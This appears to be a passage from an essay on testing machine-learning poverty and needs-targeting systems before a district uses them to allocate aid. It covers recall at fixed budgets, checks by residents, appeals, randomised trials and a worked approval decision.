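A model that is accurate overall can still be wrong about the villages that matter for the decision. Suppose the district has 100 villages and money for ten water points. Model A ranks every village correctly, except that it swaps the ten neediest with the next ten. Its rank correlation with true need is 0.99, but it picks none of the ten neediest. Model B picks the right ten and ranks the other 90 in reverse order. It is the better model for this decision, even though its correlation is −0.46.

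Algama and colleagues therefore judged their models by recall at a fixed budget:

recall = number of the k neediest places among the model's top k / k

With enough money for a quarter of Sri Lanka's units, the best models had a recall of 0.83. Ranking units by how dark they are at night, which takes only free satellite data, had a recall of 0.45. Ranking the most crowded units as the poorest did far worse than chance, at 0.016. With money for only 100 units, the best model found just 55 of the poorest 100.

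These scores measure agreement with the census index, which was itself an imperfect measure of poverty. When Algama and colleagues compared the index with government estimates of consumption poverty, only 17 divisions were among the 25 poorest on both measures. A model that copied the index perfectly would therefore miss 8 of the 25 divisions with the most consumption poverty. *How Accurate Is a Poverty Map Based on Remote Sensing Data?*, by van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues, compared a satellite-based map of Malawi with one based on the census. The two maps showed the same broad pattern, but their estimates were very different in some places.

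Recall also falls by the same amount whether a model misses the neediest village or the tenth neediest. Model A's water points went to villages that were nearly as needy, so its errors may have done little harm. An official can account for this by adding up the unmet need in the villages each model picks. The system fails if its list is no better than one the district could make from data it already has.

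### Asking residents to correct the results

All the tests so far compare the system's output with measurements that someone chose. Residents can point out what those measurements miss, but only if officials make it easy to disagree.

*Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2018) describes a trial in Niger that shows how asking communities to check a list can go wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 318 villages to choose recipients of cash by community ranking, by a proxy means test, or by a formula meant to identify households short of food. Each village then held a meeting to correct the list. The meetings approved more than 99 per cent of the households, whichever method had picked them. Yet households chosen by the proxy means test consumed 15 per cent less than those chosen by the community. Field reports suggest that people avoided disagreeing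 with a list that officials had presented to them.

It would be better to interview residents privately and include some statements that are known to be false. If people accept 95 per cent of the true statements about their village and 90 per cent of the false ones, their agreement means almost nothing. If they reject most of the false ones, it is worth taking their other corrections seriously. (The interviewer should explain afterwards which statements were false.)

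Officials should record why residents correct the system, as well as how often. If a resident says the pump broke in March, an inspector can check that. If she says the village needs a footbridge but the system considers only water, clinics and cash, better predictions won't fix the omission. If she agrees with the facts but would put the clinic first, the system may not have made a mistake.

Officials should also compare the system with what the district could do without it. One option is a short survey, such as a proxy means test, which Aiken and colleagues found more accurate than phone data in Bangladesh, though phone data made sense for small budgets. The other is unconditional cash, which doesn't require anyone to work out what a household lacks. If the system recommends a $6,000 water point for a village of 100 households, officials could hold a secret ballot on whether to build it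 or give each household $60. A vote for cash might mean that the system is wrong, or that residents don't know their well contains arsenic. Officials should find out which before they build anything.

### Appeals and test cases

Algama and colleagues recommend that residents be able to appeal decisions based on a poverty map, but they haven't tested this. Appeals mainly provide evidence of people being wrongly denied aid, because those who wrongly receive it rarely complain.

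Suppose a district turns down 1,000 households, 50 appeal and 30 win. The 60 per cent success rate covers only households that appealed, and the 3 per cent of refusals overturned leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. To estimate how many refusals were wrong in total, officials could visit a random 100 of the 950 households that didn't appeal. If 10 of those 100 should have received aid, there are probably about 95 such households among the 950. Together with the 30 that won their appeals, that makes about 125 wrongly refused households, and appeals corrected only about a quarter of these mistakes.

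Residents can also help to write the test. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Wikipedia, whose editors assemble data and check the output of models that judge the quality of edits. A district could ask nurses, teachers and residents to describe 100 households and agree which need help, then withhold these cases from the developers. People without technical training can do this kind of work. The Block Center's *CommunityAI* describes a set of cards with possible failures, such as a wrong decision about who is eligible, which social workers use to consider how these failures might arise in their jobs. The article doesn't report how many real failures the cards have helped to find.

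Zent and colleagues warn that people's standards can change as they judge a system's results. Officials should therefore record the agreed answers before anyone sees the system's predictions, and treat later changes of mind as a reason for a second round.

### Does consultation tire people or favour the powerful?

Critics object that consultation tires people and hands decisions to local elites, and there is better evidence for the concern about elites. In Niger, some committee members tried to manipulate the rankings, and almost half of those surveyed thought members might try to benefit themselves. Tiredness had no effect on overall accuracy, although the committees seemed to do slightly worse on the households they ranked last.

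The way officials consult people affects the results. In the Niger villages that used community ranking, three committees ranked households separately, and averaging their rankings reduced the damage from manipulation and ignorance. *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) compared ways of choosing projects in 250 Afghan villages. Elites had more influence in consultation meetings than in secret ballots, and people were more satisfied with the ballots. But more participation doesn't always help. *Skill versus Voice in Local Development* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel) found that in Sierra Leone, encouraging communities to delegate to skilled members led to better results than leaving chiefs in control, while attempts to increase participation largely failed.

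A district can reasonably consult people through short private interviews, separate groups and secret ballots. It should not consult them if it does not intend to change anything in response, because doing so would take up their time and make the system look more legitimate than it is.

### A trial of outcomes

A system can pass all the tests described so far without making anybody better off. To find out whether it helps, the district would have to run a randomised trial that gives villages equal budgets and varies only how spending is decided. The model's output would determine spending in one group, residents would choose by secret ballot in another, and officials would spend the money as they usually do in a third. A fourth group could receive cash.

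Before the trial starts, researchers should publish the outcomes they will measure, such as hunger, children's illnesses and hours spent fetching water. If they instead measured 20 unrelated outcomes and chose which to report afterwards, they would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" result even if the model made no difference. Surveyors who don't know how each village chose its project should return after a year or two and interview a random sample of all households, including those that got nothing.

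Suppose 40 per cent of households suffer at least one of the listed harms, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 30 per cent. If households were independent, they would need about 353 in each group. With 25 households from each village and a within-village correlation of 0.1, they would need 3.4 times as many, or about 1,200 households in 48 villages for each group. Three groups would require 144 villages.

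The model and the residents will often choose the same project, and villages where they do provide no evidence about which chooses better. If they agree in 60 per cent of villages, an advantage of 10 points where they disagree shrinks to 4 points overall, and a trial that includes every village would need about six times as many villages as one limited to those where they disagree. It is therefore better to get both choices for every village first, then randomise only the villages where they differ.

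No published trial appears to have let a model choose what communities received. The Niger trial came close by comparing formulas with residents' choices, but the formulas only decided who got cash, not whether to provide cash or a well. In the first few months, cash improved food security most among households chosen by the proxy means test. A model's choices would also have to be compared with those communities make themselves, which Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib (2021) tested for safe water in rural Bangladesh. According to the AEA RCT Registry, letting communities decide increased the use of safe water by about 80 per cent compared with an outside provider making the same decisions, but only when the rules limited the influence of elites by requiring unanimous decisions at a well-attended meeting.

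The system fails if villages where it chose do no better than villages where residents did, since residents can choose without it.

### Approving or rejecting a system for the district

Suppose the district has 200 villages, and a company offers it a system that estimates how many households in each village lack safe water and recommends a project. The company built the system from 5,000 interviews in 20 villages in the next district. It says the system is 90 per cent accurate, based on randomly splitting the people interviewed into one group for building the system and another for testing it.

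The official ignores that figure. She picks 100 of her own villages at random and has surveyors interview 25 households in each, which costs $25,000 at $10 an interview. Most households lack safe water in 30 of these villages, 8 of which are in the hills.

| Test | Standard she set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the 30 neediest villages | Clearly better than ranking by distance from the road | Pass: it finds 21, distance finds 14 and chance would find 9 |
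| Finding the 8 neediest of 20 hill villages | Better than chance | Fail: it finds 3, as chance would |
| 90 per cent intervals | Contain the truth in at least 84 of 100 villages | Fail: 81, but she can correct them |
| Private interviews with residents | People reject most false statements and few true ones | Pass: they reject 70 per cent of the false and 10 per cent of the true |
| Outcomes | Less harm than when residents choose | No trial |

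When residents correct the system, they most often say it left out what they needed most, usually a road or a bridge. The official therefore refuses to let the system choose projects. No trial evidence supports the system, and it can't recommend anything that isn't on its list.

It might still help her decide where to send surveyors next. They have not visited 100 villages, and she will have them survey all 20 that are in the hills. For the other 80, she corrects the intervals using the lowland villages already surveyed. Of these, 22 are short of safe water, which is just enough to limit wrongly cleared villages to 5 per cent. The system then clears 40 villages, flags 10 as short of water and can't classify 30. Engineers will test the water in the flagged villages before they drill, so surveyors need to visit only 50 villages instead of 100, which saves $12,500. She should expect the system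 to clear about one village that is short of water, so all 40 cleared villages can appeal, and surveyors will check a few of them at random.

She should approve the system for this one purpose for a year if the company charges $5,000, but reject it and survey every village if it charges $15,000. She can't run the outcome trial alone, because it needs 144 villages where the model and residents disagree. If they disagree in 40 per cent of her 200 villages, she has only 80, so she would have to persuade neighbouring districts to join.
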